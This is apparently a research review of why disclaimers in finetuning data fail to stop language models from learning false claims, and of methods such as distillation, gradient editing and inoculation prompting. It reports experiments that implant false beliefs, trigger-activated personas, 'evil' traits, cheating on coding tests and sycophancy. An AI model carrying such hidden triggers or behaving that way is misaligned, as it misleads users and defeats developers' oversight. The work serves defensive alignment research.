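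A better test would start with a model that repeats the claim after a warning and denies it otherwise. Researchers could create one by training on disclaimed documents together with accurate documents that have no disclaimer, then continue training on the disclaimed documents alone. If the model kept denying the claim when there was no warning, throughout a long run and in several repeats of the experiment, the instability explanation would be wrong for that kind of training. If the model stopped denying the claim, they could repeat the test without weight decay to see whether weight decay was the cause.

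### Pretending as a role, or as less to learn

Slocum and colleagues suggest that, when used in chats, the instruction to pretend prevented belief because the training changed only the role the model was playing. This would explain why the instruction worked less well when placed above documents, which have no assistant to play a role, and why plain disclaimers failed. But the explanation was designed to fit these results, so they can't also confirm it.

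A new prediction is that the claim should return when a prompt restores the role. Dubiński and colleagues tested something similar with a persona. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on harmless facts from Hitler's biography, such as Wagner being a favourite composer, along with thousands of ordinary examples. The questions about Hitler had a distinctive format. When the researchers used that format to ask the model its name, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

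They then trained ten models with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time without the instruction. When the instruction was present, the models they analysed gave the name close to 100% of the time. The training had therefore stored the persona in the weights, and the instruction controlled when it appeared.

This fits the role explanation, but other results from the experiment fit it less well. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the persona in a substantial share of answers. If the model had tied the persona to the role and not to the words, a prompt that rules out the role should have prevented this. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. When the researchers trained models with a different instruction,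 which mentioned a well-known 20th-century person, the persona returned only after prompts that closely resembled that instruction.

Tan and colleagues offer another explanation, which doesn't require a role. If an instruction already makes the model produce the training text, the text is less surprising and training has less to change. In the last row of the toy model's table, for example, $a$ stays at −4 because the logit with the instruction is already 4.

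Wichers and colleagues express the same idea as a formula. Let $T^*$ be the level of a trait in the training answers, and $T_{\text{prompt}}$ the level that the original model shows when given the instruction. After training with the instruction, the change in the model's behaviour without it is

$$\Delta = k\,(T^* - T_{\text{prompt}})$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the training answers score 90 out of 100 for brevity, and the original model scores 30 by default and 80 when told to be brief. With $k = 1$, training with the instruction raises its ordinary brevity by only 10 points. Training without the instruction would raise it by 60.

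They estimated $k$ for 32 combinations of trait, training answers and instruction in GPT-4.1 mini and found that it was consistently close to 1. In the toy model, only half of the change carries over. If the measured value also applied to false claims, a warning that didn't make the claim easier to predict would give almost no protection, as happened with plausible claims. But that value wouldn't explain the weaker belief in egregious claims. The measured $k$ was slightly lower for larger changes, which could help explain the weaker belief, but the difference is probably too small to account for it.

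Several other results support this explanation:

- An instruction that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards. Across four settings, Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.
- The instruction didn't have to assign a role. To stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers, they added statements such as "The above solution is correct" to the training prompts, and most of these statements worked.
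- Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. When they restored the instruction, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and about 22% if another model had written them. A model's own answers are less surprising to it, so they should change it less.

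In one exception, none of the instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried on the base model Qwen2-7B made it cheat on coding problems before training, but they still reduced the cheating it learned. The instructions may have made cheating more likely without making it the model's usual answer. The disclaimer that summarised the invented world is a more serious difficulty. A model should find a claim easier to predict after reading a summary of it, yet this disclaimer barely weakened belief in plausible claims. If the loss also covered the summary, the model could have learned the claim from it, so a fairer test would leave the summary out of the loss.

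Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by finetuning a model on chats whose system prompt presents the claim as true, with no mention of pretending. They could use one of the persuasive prompts that Slocum and colleagues wrote for an unmodified model, then remove the prompt after training. If the model went back to recommending 350°F for cakes, the instruction to pretend probably works by leaving less to learn. If it still recommended 450°F, pretending would matter in its own right, as the role explanation predicts.

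## What the statistics of training text teach about denials and sources

Gradient descent may not be the only reason models lose warnings. Before finetuning, a model has learned from ordinary text which words often appear together, how people use denials, and which kinds of writing tend to agree with other sources. Any of these could affect what it learns from a document that carries a disclaimer.

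### Words that appear together

A denial contains almost the same words as the claim it denies. "The lighthouse at Port Ellery did not burn down in 1911" mentions the lighthouse together with burning and 1911, and so does a report of the fire placed under a disclaimer. If models learned facts mainly from which words appear together, both texts would reinforce the false claim.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested how well co-occurrence predicts what a model knows. They used four open models, GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo, because the training data, a collection called the Pile, is public. For each subject $s$ and possible answer $o$, they counted the documents that contain both and calculated

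$$P(o \mid s) = \frac{N(s, o)}{N(s)}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of documents that mention the subject.

The models recalled a fact more often when this share was high. Among the plausible answers to each type of question, the word that appeared most often with the subject was right about 60% of the time. GPT-J, the largest of the four models, was right no more often than that. For example, it named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, but the right answer was Nokia. Google appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents and Nokia in 1,744. Finetuning the models on facts of this kind improved their accuracy but didn't remove the pattern.

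In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more training documents than the right answer did. That figure needs a baseline, because when the right answer is rare, almost any wrong answer will be more common. GPT-J's wrong answers also appeared, on average, in about a third of the documents that mentioned the subject. This is better evidence, because randomly chosen words would probably appear in far fewer of them.

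Newer work on OLMo, a family of models with public training data, also finds that frequency matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, from early in pretraining, a fact's frequency strongly predicted recall, and that the correlation grew over time. This fits the early fall in OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts, which also suggested that models learn associations first. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that a model was more likely to represent a relation in a simple linear form if the relation's subjects and objects often appeared together in the training data.

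These counts don't separate assertions from denials. If 12 of the 30 documents that mention the lighthouse report the fire and 15 deny it, $P(\text{fire} \mid \text{lighthouse})$ is 27/30, or 0.9, just as if all 27 had reported it. But the studies didn't vary how many of the documents were denials, so they don't show that a model would treat the two cases alike.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, came closer to testing this. They finetuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on invented facts such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", each written in ten ways. Then they measured how much more likely the answer was after "is" than after "is not":

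$$\text{negation ratio} = \frac{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}$$

A model that had learned the fact should give a ratio well above 1. The finetuned models gave a ratio close to 1, although they assigned Copperton a much higher probability than other cities. They had learned to associate Copperton with Andoria and its capital, whether or not the sentence contained "not".

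The researchers also wrote passages that link a country to its capital only indirectly. Each passage gives several cities a colour and then says which colour the capital has, so the right city appears with the country no more often than the others do. Models trained on these passages did distinguish "is" from "is not", and they reasoned much better with the facts than models trained on plain statements. Llama 3 8B answered simple questions perfectly after either kind of training, but on questions that combined two facts, it scored 92.5% after training on the indirect passages and 38.8% after training on plain statements.

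Slocum and colleagues finetuned models on false documents without disclaimers. The models could use the claims in estimates several steps removed from them, so they had learned more than which words go together. The documents were also far more varied than ten sentence patterns. If models trained on disclaimed documents do equally well on such estimates, word association can't fully explain what they learned either.

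Negated sentences could also help show whether the main problem is co-occurrence or the distance between the denial and the claim. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected bushfire posts worked well, but they replaced the false wording, which removed the false pairing of words. "The lighthouse did not burn down" keeps that pairing. Training on this sentence should work little better than training on a disclaimed report if co-occurrence is the main problem, but much better if distance is.

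### How common denials are

Training text contains plenty of ordinary negation. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) cites figures showing that 23% to 30% of sentences in online reviews, conversations and books contain negation. Tan and Blanco cite just over 13% for biomedical papers. *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) found explicit negation in 26% of customer service tweets and cites 13.5% for a broader collection. The studies used different lists of negating words, so comparisons between types of text are only approximate.

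Negation is less common in many of the datasets used to train and test language understanding than in general English, and models can often ignore it and still answer correctly. Hossain and colleagues called a negation important if removing it would change the right answer. They compared the scores of RoBERTa, an early transformer similar to BERT, on examples with important and unimportant negations.

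| Dataset | Sentences with negation | Negations that are unimportant | Score, unimportant | Score, important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 14.5% | 45.1% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| SST-2 (opinions in film reviews) | 16.0% | 63.0% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| QQP (questions with the same meaning) | 8.1% | 97.4% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| QNLI (whether a text answers a question) | 8.7% | 97.7% | 0.92 | 0.67 |

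*Results from Hossain and colleagues. The scores are macro F1, where 1 is perfect.*

A model trained on QNLI can ignore "not" and do almost as well, and RoBERTa did much worse when the word mattered. This may help explain why early finetuned models failed. It is a weaker explanation for current models, which learn mostly from general text. The models Zhou and colleagues tested had clearly seen enough negation to detect it, even when they answered wrongly.

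Counts of negated sentences don't show how often training text contains a full false report under a disclaimer. Such text is probably rare. A fact check usually quotes the false claim briefly, explains what is wrong with it and gives the correct information, rather than reprinting the whole false article under a one-line notice. Researchers could check this by searching open training collections such as the Pile for disclaimers and reading a sample of the text that follows them.

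If disclaimed reports are rare, a model has had little chance to learn that the claims in them conflict with other documents. But models easily identify disclaimed documents as false when the documents appear in a prompt, so this rarity doesn't imply that a model can't understand the disclaimer.

Developers who write their own training text can choose how many denials it contains. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a machine-written corpus based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The intended response to 20% of its factual questions is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The paper argues that without these examples a model would learn to always answer, because every question in its training would have a confident answer.

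### What a denial implies

People rarely deny something that nobody would believe. If a local newspaper reports that the mayor of Port Ellery didn't set fire to the lighthouse, readers will suspect that someone has accused the mayor. Pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words, offers another explanation for why denied claims persist. A denial is evidence that the claim is in circulation, so a model could learn about the claim from the denial.

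Negated sentences also often imply something positive. *A Question-Answer Driven Approach to Reveal Affirmative Interpretations from Verbal Negations* (2022) pairs negated sentences with what they affirm. One of its examples is "John wasn't famous prior to his TV appearance", which implies that the appearance made him famous. A model that learns from this sentence that John is famous has understood it correctly.

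A denial can even make a claim more likely to be true. Let $F$ be the possibility that the mayor set the fire and $D$ the mayor's denial. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(\neg F \mid D)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)} \times \frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(D \mid \neg F)}$$

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mayor did it. A guilty mayor would publicly deny it 30% of the time, but an innocent one would do so only 0.1% of the time, because people rarely accuse an innocent mayor. The denial therefore multiplies the odds by 300 and raises the probability to about 23%. A denial from an independent investigator should lower the probability, because an investigator is more likely to clear an innocent mayor than a guilty one.

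Inferring a rumour from a denial probably explains little of the disclaimer experiments' results. A rumour about a fire is evidence that some people believe in the fire, which doesn't justify stating the fire as a fact. A plain report should also be better evidence than a report marked as false, yet disclaimers had little or no effect on belief in plausible claims. And one disclaimer described its document as an attempt to make models believe something false, so a reader wouldn't need to assume a rumour to explain why the disclaimer was there.

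Pragmatics could matter more in pretraining, where a model may learn of some accusations only through denials. Researchers could measure the effect by finetuning models on denials of an invented accusation, some from the accused and some from independent experts, and comparing these models with one not trained on any text about the accusation.

### Learning which label to trust

Models can learn to give less weight to an unreliable source during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this with labels that had no meaning beforehand:

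1. They took 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, and replaced most of the names with random aliases. "What did Cleopatra do?" might become "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen".
2. They wrote definitions that linked an alias to a name, and began each with one of two tags. Both tags were random strings of six characters.
3. They finetuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on definitions and questions together. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did, so the model might read that "abc" was Socrates while the answers about abc fitted someone else.
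4. They finetuned the model again, on definitions of new aliases with both tags but without any questions.
5. They asked questions about the new aliases. This time all the definitions were right, so only the model's earlier experience of the tags could make a difference.

The model answered better about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it was larger in larger models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first round of training changed how the model learned in the second. The model had also learned the definitions with the unreliable tag, since it could predict the text of both kinds equally well.

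Part of the explanation may be how the gradients for different documents line up. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the loss on a definition and $g_q$ the gradient of the loss on a related question. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the loss on the question by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_q \approx -\eta\, g_d \cdot g_q$$

If the product $g_d \cdot g_q$ is positive, learning the definition also improves the answer, but if it is near zero, the model can memorise the definition without using it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the two gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag than for those without it. An effective disclaimer would have to reduce this alignment too, so that learning to predict a false report didn't change the model's answers about the lighthouse.

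In the tag experiment, distinguishing definitions by their tags could improve the model's predictions, because the tag indicated whether a definition would help with questions elsewhere in the training data. The disclaimer experiments had no such questions. Similarly, in the toy model, the claim's effect was limited to text with the warning only when other examples showed what to predict without the warning.

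The experiment also shows the limits of this kind of learning, since definitions with the unreliable tag still had some effect. In the first round, the model did slightly worse on aliases with a wrong definition than on aliases with no definition, even though believing the definition made its training questions harder. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

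In a separate test, they used "is" and "is not" as the tags, without the first round of training. The model linked aliases to names more strongly after "is" than after "is not", but the choice of tag made no difference to its answers about facts such as where the person had lived. This is one of the few tests of training on a negation next to the claim, and the result is mixed. The model may have learned too little from either kind of definition to answer the indirect questions.

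### Why credible names made no difference

Slocum and colleagues found no similar effect when they compared synthetic documents with famous names, invented names and no names. A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, which lowered belief on some tests. But it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of apparent authority may not have caused the drop.

Their documents all supported the same claim. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested what happens when sources disagree. They invented 1,000 people and wrote ten short biographies of each. Five gave one set of facts, such as birthplace and university, in one style, and the other five gave different facts in another style. After finetuning Llama 2 7B on all the biographies, they checked which version of the facts the model assigned a higher probability.

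| Styles compared | How often the model preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

*Results from Li and colleagues, where 50% means no preference.*

Researchers suggest that models prefer the styles that usually agree with other text. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added biographies without a source, and nine times as many of these supported one group as the other. The model then preferred that group's version even for other people, for whom neither version had extra support. When both groups had equal support, it had almost no preference. The same method could remove or even reverse the model's preference for newspaper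 style over the style of novels.

A source's name matters when the training data shows that other text tends to confirm what the source says. The revised documents of Slocum and colleagues gave no such evidence about the people and institutions they named. The model could still have used what it already knew about famous institutions, but 40,000 documents in agreement may have largely outweighed that knowledge. Repeating the test with fewer documents, or with documents that disagree, would show whether credibility has an effect when the evidence is less one-sided.

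### How models know that Sherlock Holmes is fictional

An obvious objection is that models handle famous fiction correctly. They are trained on the Sherlock Holmes stories and countless retellings, yet they identify Holmes as fictional. If a model can learn this from ordinary text, why can't it learn that a disclaimed report is false?

Style probably explains only a small part of why models treat Holmes as fictional, because a preference of 64% for newspapers over novels is far too weak to account for how reliably they do it. A more likely explanation is that so much other text discusses the stories as fiction. Encyclopedias, reviews and school essays call Holmes a character and name Arthur Conan Doyle as the author. To predict such sentences, a model has to connect Holmes himself with fiction, and that connection helps it predict text in thousands of different documents.

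A standard disclaimer provides much less, because a model can learn to predict it without connecting it to the lighthouse. The experiments described here don't test famous fiction directly, but researchers could test the explanation with a new novel. They could finetune one model on the novel alone, another on the novel with a label saying it is fiction, and a third on the novel together with separate reviews and encyclopedia entries. If this explanation is right, the third model should be the most likely to treat the characters as invented.

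Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that developers usually train models on text without basic information about where it came from, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping details such as web addresses during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit on news text when the right answer depended on the country. The paper suggests that publication dates or types of source could help in the same way, but only where the data contains competing answers that the label can tell apart. If the disclaimed report is the only account of what happened at Port Ellery, the data contains no competing answer to distinguish from it.

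## Training methods that make the warning hold

A disclaimer on a training document doesn't show the model how to answer a question that has no disclaimer. Developers can teach this with a second copy of the model, edited gradients, or instructions and examples that confine what the model learns to one context.

### Copying a model that has read the warning

Models handle warnings much better in a prompt than in training data, and in-context distillation uses this difference. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, gets a warning in its prompt and answers questions about the claim. The model being trained, the student, gets the same questions without the warning and learns to match the teacher's answers. For Port Ellery, the teacher's prompt would state that the reports of the fire are fictional. The teacher would answer that the lighthouse never burned down, and the student would learn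 to say so with no warning in its prompt. Like ALiT, the method takes its targets from the model itself, so nobody has to write the correct answers.

Penman tested this on the two scenarios with about 10,000 documents each, Ed Sheeran's gold medal and the invented dentist. The student trained on the false documents and the teacher's answers together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{documents}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

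The first term is the usual next-token loss, and the second is the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's predictions. The student resisted the claim in 95% of its answers about Sheeran and 100% of its answers about the dentist. Values of $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2 worked about equally well.

The teacher's answers are examples without a warning, like those that lowered the claim's score in the toy model. The high scores are not very surprising, since the student trained directly on answers that treat the claim as false. Penman created separate questions for training, but they covered the same documents as the test.

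Distillation works for other kinds of prompt too. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) distilled system prompts into small models. Llama 3.2 3B answered 59.4% of a set of medical questions correctly by default and 66.4% with a prompt optimised for the task. After standard distillation, it scored 71.0% without the prompt. The score rose to 76.3% when the student wrote the answers during training and the teacher only assessed each word, which lets the student correct its own mistakes.

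The drawback of distillation is that each new subject needs its own questions and teacher answers. Penman didn't run it on the 24 novelists and 50 mixed subjects because that would have taken about 1,000 more questions. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that building and evaluating a useful teacher takes resources even when the teacher is a copy of the student.

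### Goggles: editing the gradient

Penman designed Goggles, a small network that edits the gradients reaching a LoRA adapter, to avoid this repeated work. Penman trains it once for a particular base model, adapter setup and epistemic frame (the stance the model should take toward the text, such as treating it as fiction). The frozen network then works on new documents, which carry no label.

Finetuning with Goggles goes as follows:

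1. The model processes some false documents, and the usual next-token loss produces a gradient $g_k$ for the adapter.
2. At each token, the editor receives the vector entering the adapted matrix, the gradient at the matrix's output, and a summary of what the adapter already adds there.
3. The editor turns these into a correction for each token and averages the corrections over the document to get $\hat{r}_k$.
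4. Adam, a common form of gradient descent, updates the adapter's weights $\phi$ using the sum:

$$\phi_k = \text{Adam}(\phi_{k-1},\; g_k + \hat{r}_k)$$

Ordinary documents in the same training run still produce their usual gradients, so a developer can limit the frame to text known to be false.

To train the editor, Penman finetuned many practice adapters in blocks of 20 steps. After each block, the resulting model answered questions, and the outer loss compared its answers with those of a teacher that had the frame in its prompt:

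$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \sum_s \left[\text{KL}_{\text{claim}}(\phi_s) + \lambda\, \text{KL}_{\text{locality}}(\phi_s)\right]$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the editor's weights, and $\phi_s$ is the adapter after replaying a short stretch of its training from step $s$. $\text{KL}_{\text{claim}}$ covers questions about the false documents, and $\text{KL}_{\text{locality}}$ covers unrelated questions, where the model shouldn't change. Penman weighted the two terms equally ($\lambda = 1$). The replays make it possible to calculate how each correction affected the later answers. In effect, the editor learns to correct ordinary finetuning so that it gives roughly the same result as distillation.

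| Scenario | Labels in the documents | In-context distillation | Goggles, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Invented dentist | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Invented novelists | 0.01 | Not run | 0.89 |
| Mixed invented subjects | 0.12 | Not run | 0.94 |

*Share of answers that resisted the claim, from Penman. An appendix gives 0.90 for both methods on the Sheeran scenario.*

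The frame can be more specific than "fiction". Penman trained a second editor to make models attribute the false content to a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On the dentist scenario, 79% of the resisting answers named Redwood. None of the answers to neutral questions did, so the model hadn't learned to repeat the attribution everywhere.

Goggles did little measurable damage to other knowledge. Penman's models all scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and between 0.45 and 0.49 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions and an uncertainty of about 0.07, so it could miss a modest loss. Penman also checked true facts connected with the invented subjects. Answers drifted by 0.003 after ordinary finetuning, 0.007 with the fiction frame, and 0.033 with the Redwood frame.

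Penman removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. An editor trained only on short practice runs scored 0.15 on the Sheeran scenario, and the adapter it produced scored just 0.12 and 0.04 on the two general benchmarks. Restricting the editor to one learned direction instead of 32 cut its score on the novelists to 0.26. When Penman averaged the tokens before the editor processed them, or hid the adapter's current state from the editor, training broke down. The right correction evidently depends on the text and on what the adapter has already learned, so a fixed push towards "fiction" isn't enough.

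Training the editor takes much more compute than using it. Training took 700 outer steps, each with 20 finetuning steps in every parallel run, for a total of 14,000 finetuning steps per run before the replays. A single adapter for the Sheeran scenario took 656 steps. Training was also sensitive to how the practice runs were lengthened, and four other schedules failed. A developer has to repeat all this for each new frame or base model, so training an editor is worthwhile only if it will be used on many subjects.

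Penman also tested whether the frame would survive further finetuning that pushed the model back towards the claim. The frame survived, but the effects of earlier interventions wore off. This is encouraging because a developer may well train a model again after teaching it to treat a document as fiction.

These results come from one author, who tested one 8-billion-parameter model and trained only adapters. The editor's training included other scenarios from the collection that supplied Sheeran and the dentist, so those documents weren't an entirely new kind of text. The base model itself judged the answers for the novelists and mixed subjects. Penman also warns that the frame may not take effect if the learning rate is lower than the one used to train the editor. The two long scenarios used a lower rate, but they also ran for over 30 times as many steps as the short ones, which may have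 compensated for it.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, give independent evidence that changing the gradient can stop a model from learning what its data demonstrate. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and found the direction in its internal vectors that corresponds to being "evil". After one pass through the data, the model scored 90 out of 100 for evilness. When they forced the gradient along that direction to point away from the trait, the model scored 0.5. When they trained on harmless data, forcing the gradient to point towards the trait raised the score from 0 to 98, so an edited gradient can also implant something that the text doesn't contain. Their method made the model incoherent when they used it for more than one pass, and it requires a known direction for the trait, whereas Goggles learns its own corrections.

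### Inoculation prompting and the apparent conflict

Inoculation prompting asks for an unwanted trait only during training. It changes only the prompts and uses the ordinary gradient. Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model often wrote in capitals after training but almost never in Spanish.

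The method can also make a model rely less on a misleading pattern in its training data. Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews on data in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high rating. Including an instruction during training to rate such reviews more highly made the model rely less on this pattern once they removed the instruction. The best version recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data.

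These results seem to conflict with the failure of disclaimers. Disclaimers and inoculation prompts both give the model a reason not to take the training text at face value, and both are absent during testing. But a model trained with disclaimers often still treats the claim as true, while a model trained with a good inoculation prompt mostly doesn't show the trait.

The best-supported explanation is that an inoculation prompt tells the model to produce the text that follows, whereas a disclaimer only comments on it, so the inoculation prompt leaves training less to change. Grant and colleagues found that, before any training, prompts asking for evil answers lowered the average loss on the malicious data from 3.70 to 3.36 per token, making a typical token about 41% more likely. Neutral prompts raised the loss to 3.83. After training, the evilness score was 92 with no defence and 32 with a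 rotation of three evil prompts, while neutral prompts left 95% of the trait in place.

The prompt also has to refer to something the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then protected against learning Spanish about as well as the plain instruction did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* applied a similar idea to a 120-billion-parameter model. O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode, then finetuned it on risky advice with a prompt placing it in that mode. Without the prompt, it gave risky advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model that was finetuned with the same prompts but wasn't trained on the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting still did better, and the results didn't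 carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters.

This suggests that a developer could teach a model what a disclaimer implies before using the disclaimer in training. Slocum and colleagues tried something similar by training a model on descriptions of synthetic document finetuning, and it didn't help. But the quarantine documents mostly showed example conversations in which the AI's behaviour depended on the mode, and such examples may teach more than an explanation does.

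Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general inoculation prompts work well in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts, but finetuning on ready-made answers works best with quite specific prompts. Disclaimed documents are also ready-made text, and "this is false" is very general. Specificity isn't enough, though, since a disclaimer that identified the false parts did little better on plausible claims.

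Making the text more likely can't be the only way to protect a model either. Grant and colleagues also tested preventative steering, which adds the "evil" direction to the model's internal vectors during training and removes it afterwards. At the strength they mainly used, this raised the loss on the malicious answers but still greatly reduced the trait. Researchers could test the explanation for disclaimers with little compute by taking the documents about baking at 450°F and measuring, before any finetuning, how likely the claim's words are after each kind of warning. If the explanation is right, the instruction to pretend should make those words much more likely, and a plain disclaimer should hardly change their likelihood.

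### Are the two kinds of experiment measuring the same thing?

Part of the conflict may come from different definitions of success. Tan and colleagues' "malicious, evil assistant" prompt prevented most of the wider misbehaviour that comes from training on insecure code, but the models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed. They had learned what the examples showed, just as a model trained on disclaimed documents learns the claim. Different definitions of success can't explain the Spanish result, where the model didn't keep a trait that was present in every training answer.

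Suppressing a claim with a disclaimer is also harder when the model has no other answer to give. A model trained only on false claims about an invented dentist has no true account to give instead, whereas a model that stops speaking Spanish can answer in English. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports a similar problem with models that agree with users' false claims. A good answer has to reject the false claim and give the correct one, and inoculation prompting rarely produced such corrections. But the lack of another answer doesn't explain why disclaimers fail for claims about baking cakes, since the model could already give the usual temperature of 350°F before finetuning.

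Some of the success of inoculation may also be a side effect of using the same prompt throughout training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can make a learned trait depend on that prompt. Removing the prompt then removes the trait, even if the developer wanted to keep it. The size of this effect varies between experiments. Grant and colleagues found little protection from neutral prompts, but they also found that a single inoculation prompt protected better than a rotation of several. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, real inoculation prompts reduced misbehaviour more than placebos did, and the strongest cut it from about 7% of answers to 0.3% or less.

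A fixed disclaimer doesn't have this effect even though a fixed prompt can, possibly because a user's question already looks nothing like a training document. The missing disclaimer is then only one of many differences, and nothing singles it out as the important one. In the inoculation experiments, the training examples and the test questions are both chats, so the missing instruction stands out more.

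Inoculation is also less complete than the usual tests suggest. Dubiński and colleagues found that innocent prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" brought back misbehaviour in models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt. The same prompts didn't cause misbehaviour in the original model. Training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers, instead of another model's, removed the misbehaviour under prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning, but this didn't work reliably for other models. Developers may also struggle to find a suitable inoculation prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), many of the prompts failed to draw out the harmful behaviour, possibly because the model refused the request.

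Disclaimers and inoculation prompts therefore differ partly in degree, because disclaimers do weaken belief in the least plausible claims, and inoculation prompts leave traces that some prompts can reveal. The instruction to pretend is the most useful comparison because it blocked false claims rather than traits, and it did so only when it told an assistant to state them.

### Adding examples without the instruction

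Standard inoculation, like a disclaimer, leaves no training examples without the added text. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* with a small number of clean examples. In their six experiments, most training answers combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French with capital letters, while the clean 5% showed only the wanted trait. The researchers repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training, and paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

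In all six experiments, models trained with this method, stratified inoculation prompting, showed less of the unwanted trait under other prompts than models trained with standard inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation prompt still attached helped less, so the gain didn't come from repetition alone. Some of the clean examples had prompts that directly negated the inoculation prompt, which encourages the model to distinguish "always write in capitals" from "never write in capitals". This distinction matters because opposite prompts have brought back inoculated traits in other experiments.

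For a disclaimer, the equivalent would be a few accurate reports about Port Ellery with no disclaimer, repeated often in varied forms. Nobody has tested this on false claims. The results on traits suggest that the accurate set would have to contain very few false reports. When the researchers replaced answers that lacked the unwanted trait with answers that showed it, the trait appeared much more often under ordinary prompts, but the reverse replacement had little effect. So if a developer isn't sure whether a report is true, it would be safer to leave it under the disclaimer.

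*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written instruction with a trained label that users can't reproduce by typing. The change reduced cheating on coding problems, but on a maths task the models agreed with wrong answers more often than they did after stratified inoculation.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer has to supply | Extra work for each new subject | Tests on false claims |
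|---|---|---|---|
| In-context distillation | A teacher with a warning in its prompt | Questions and teacher answers | Two scenarios, one model |
| Goggles | A gradient editor for the frame and base model | None, once the false documents are identified | Four scenarios, one model |
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that draws out the training text | Possibly a new instruction | Instruction to pretend, which worked in chats |
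| Stratified inoculation prompting | An instruction and clean examples | Clean examples | None |

For one or two important falsehoods, distillation is the simplest method with direct evidence. Goggles could take fewer resources for hundreds of subjects, if it works on larger models. Inoculation suits chat training data better than web pages, because a chat includes a request where the developer can write the instruction.

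All four methods require the developer to know which text is false or unwanted. A developer who knows that can often leave the text out or correct it instead. Training on it makes more sense when the text contains something else worth learning, or when the model needs to learn about the false story itself, for example to help someone check a rumour about Port Ellery.
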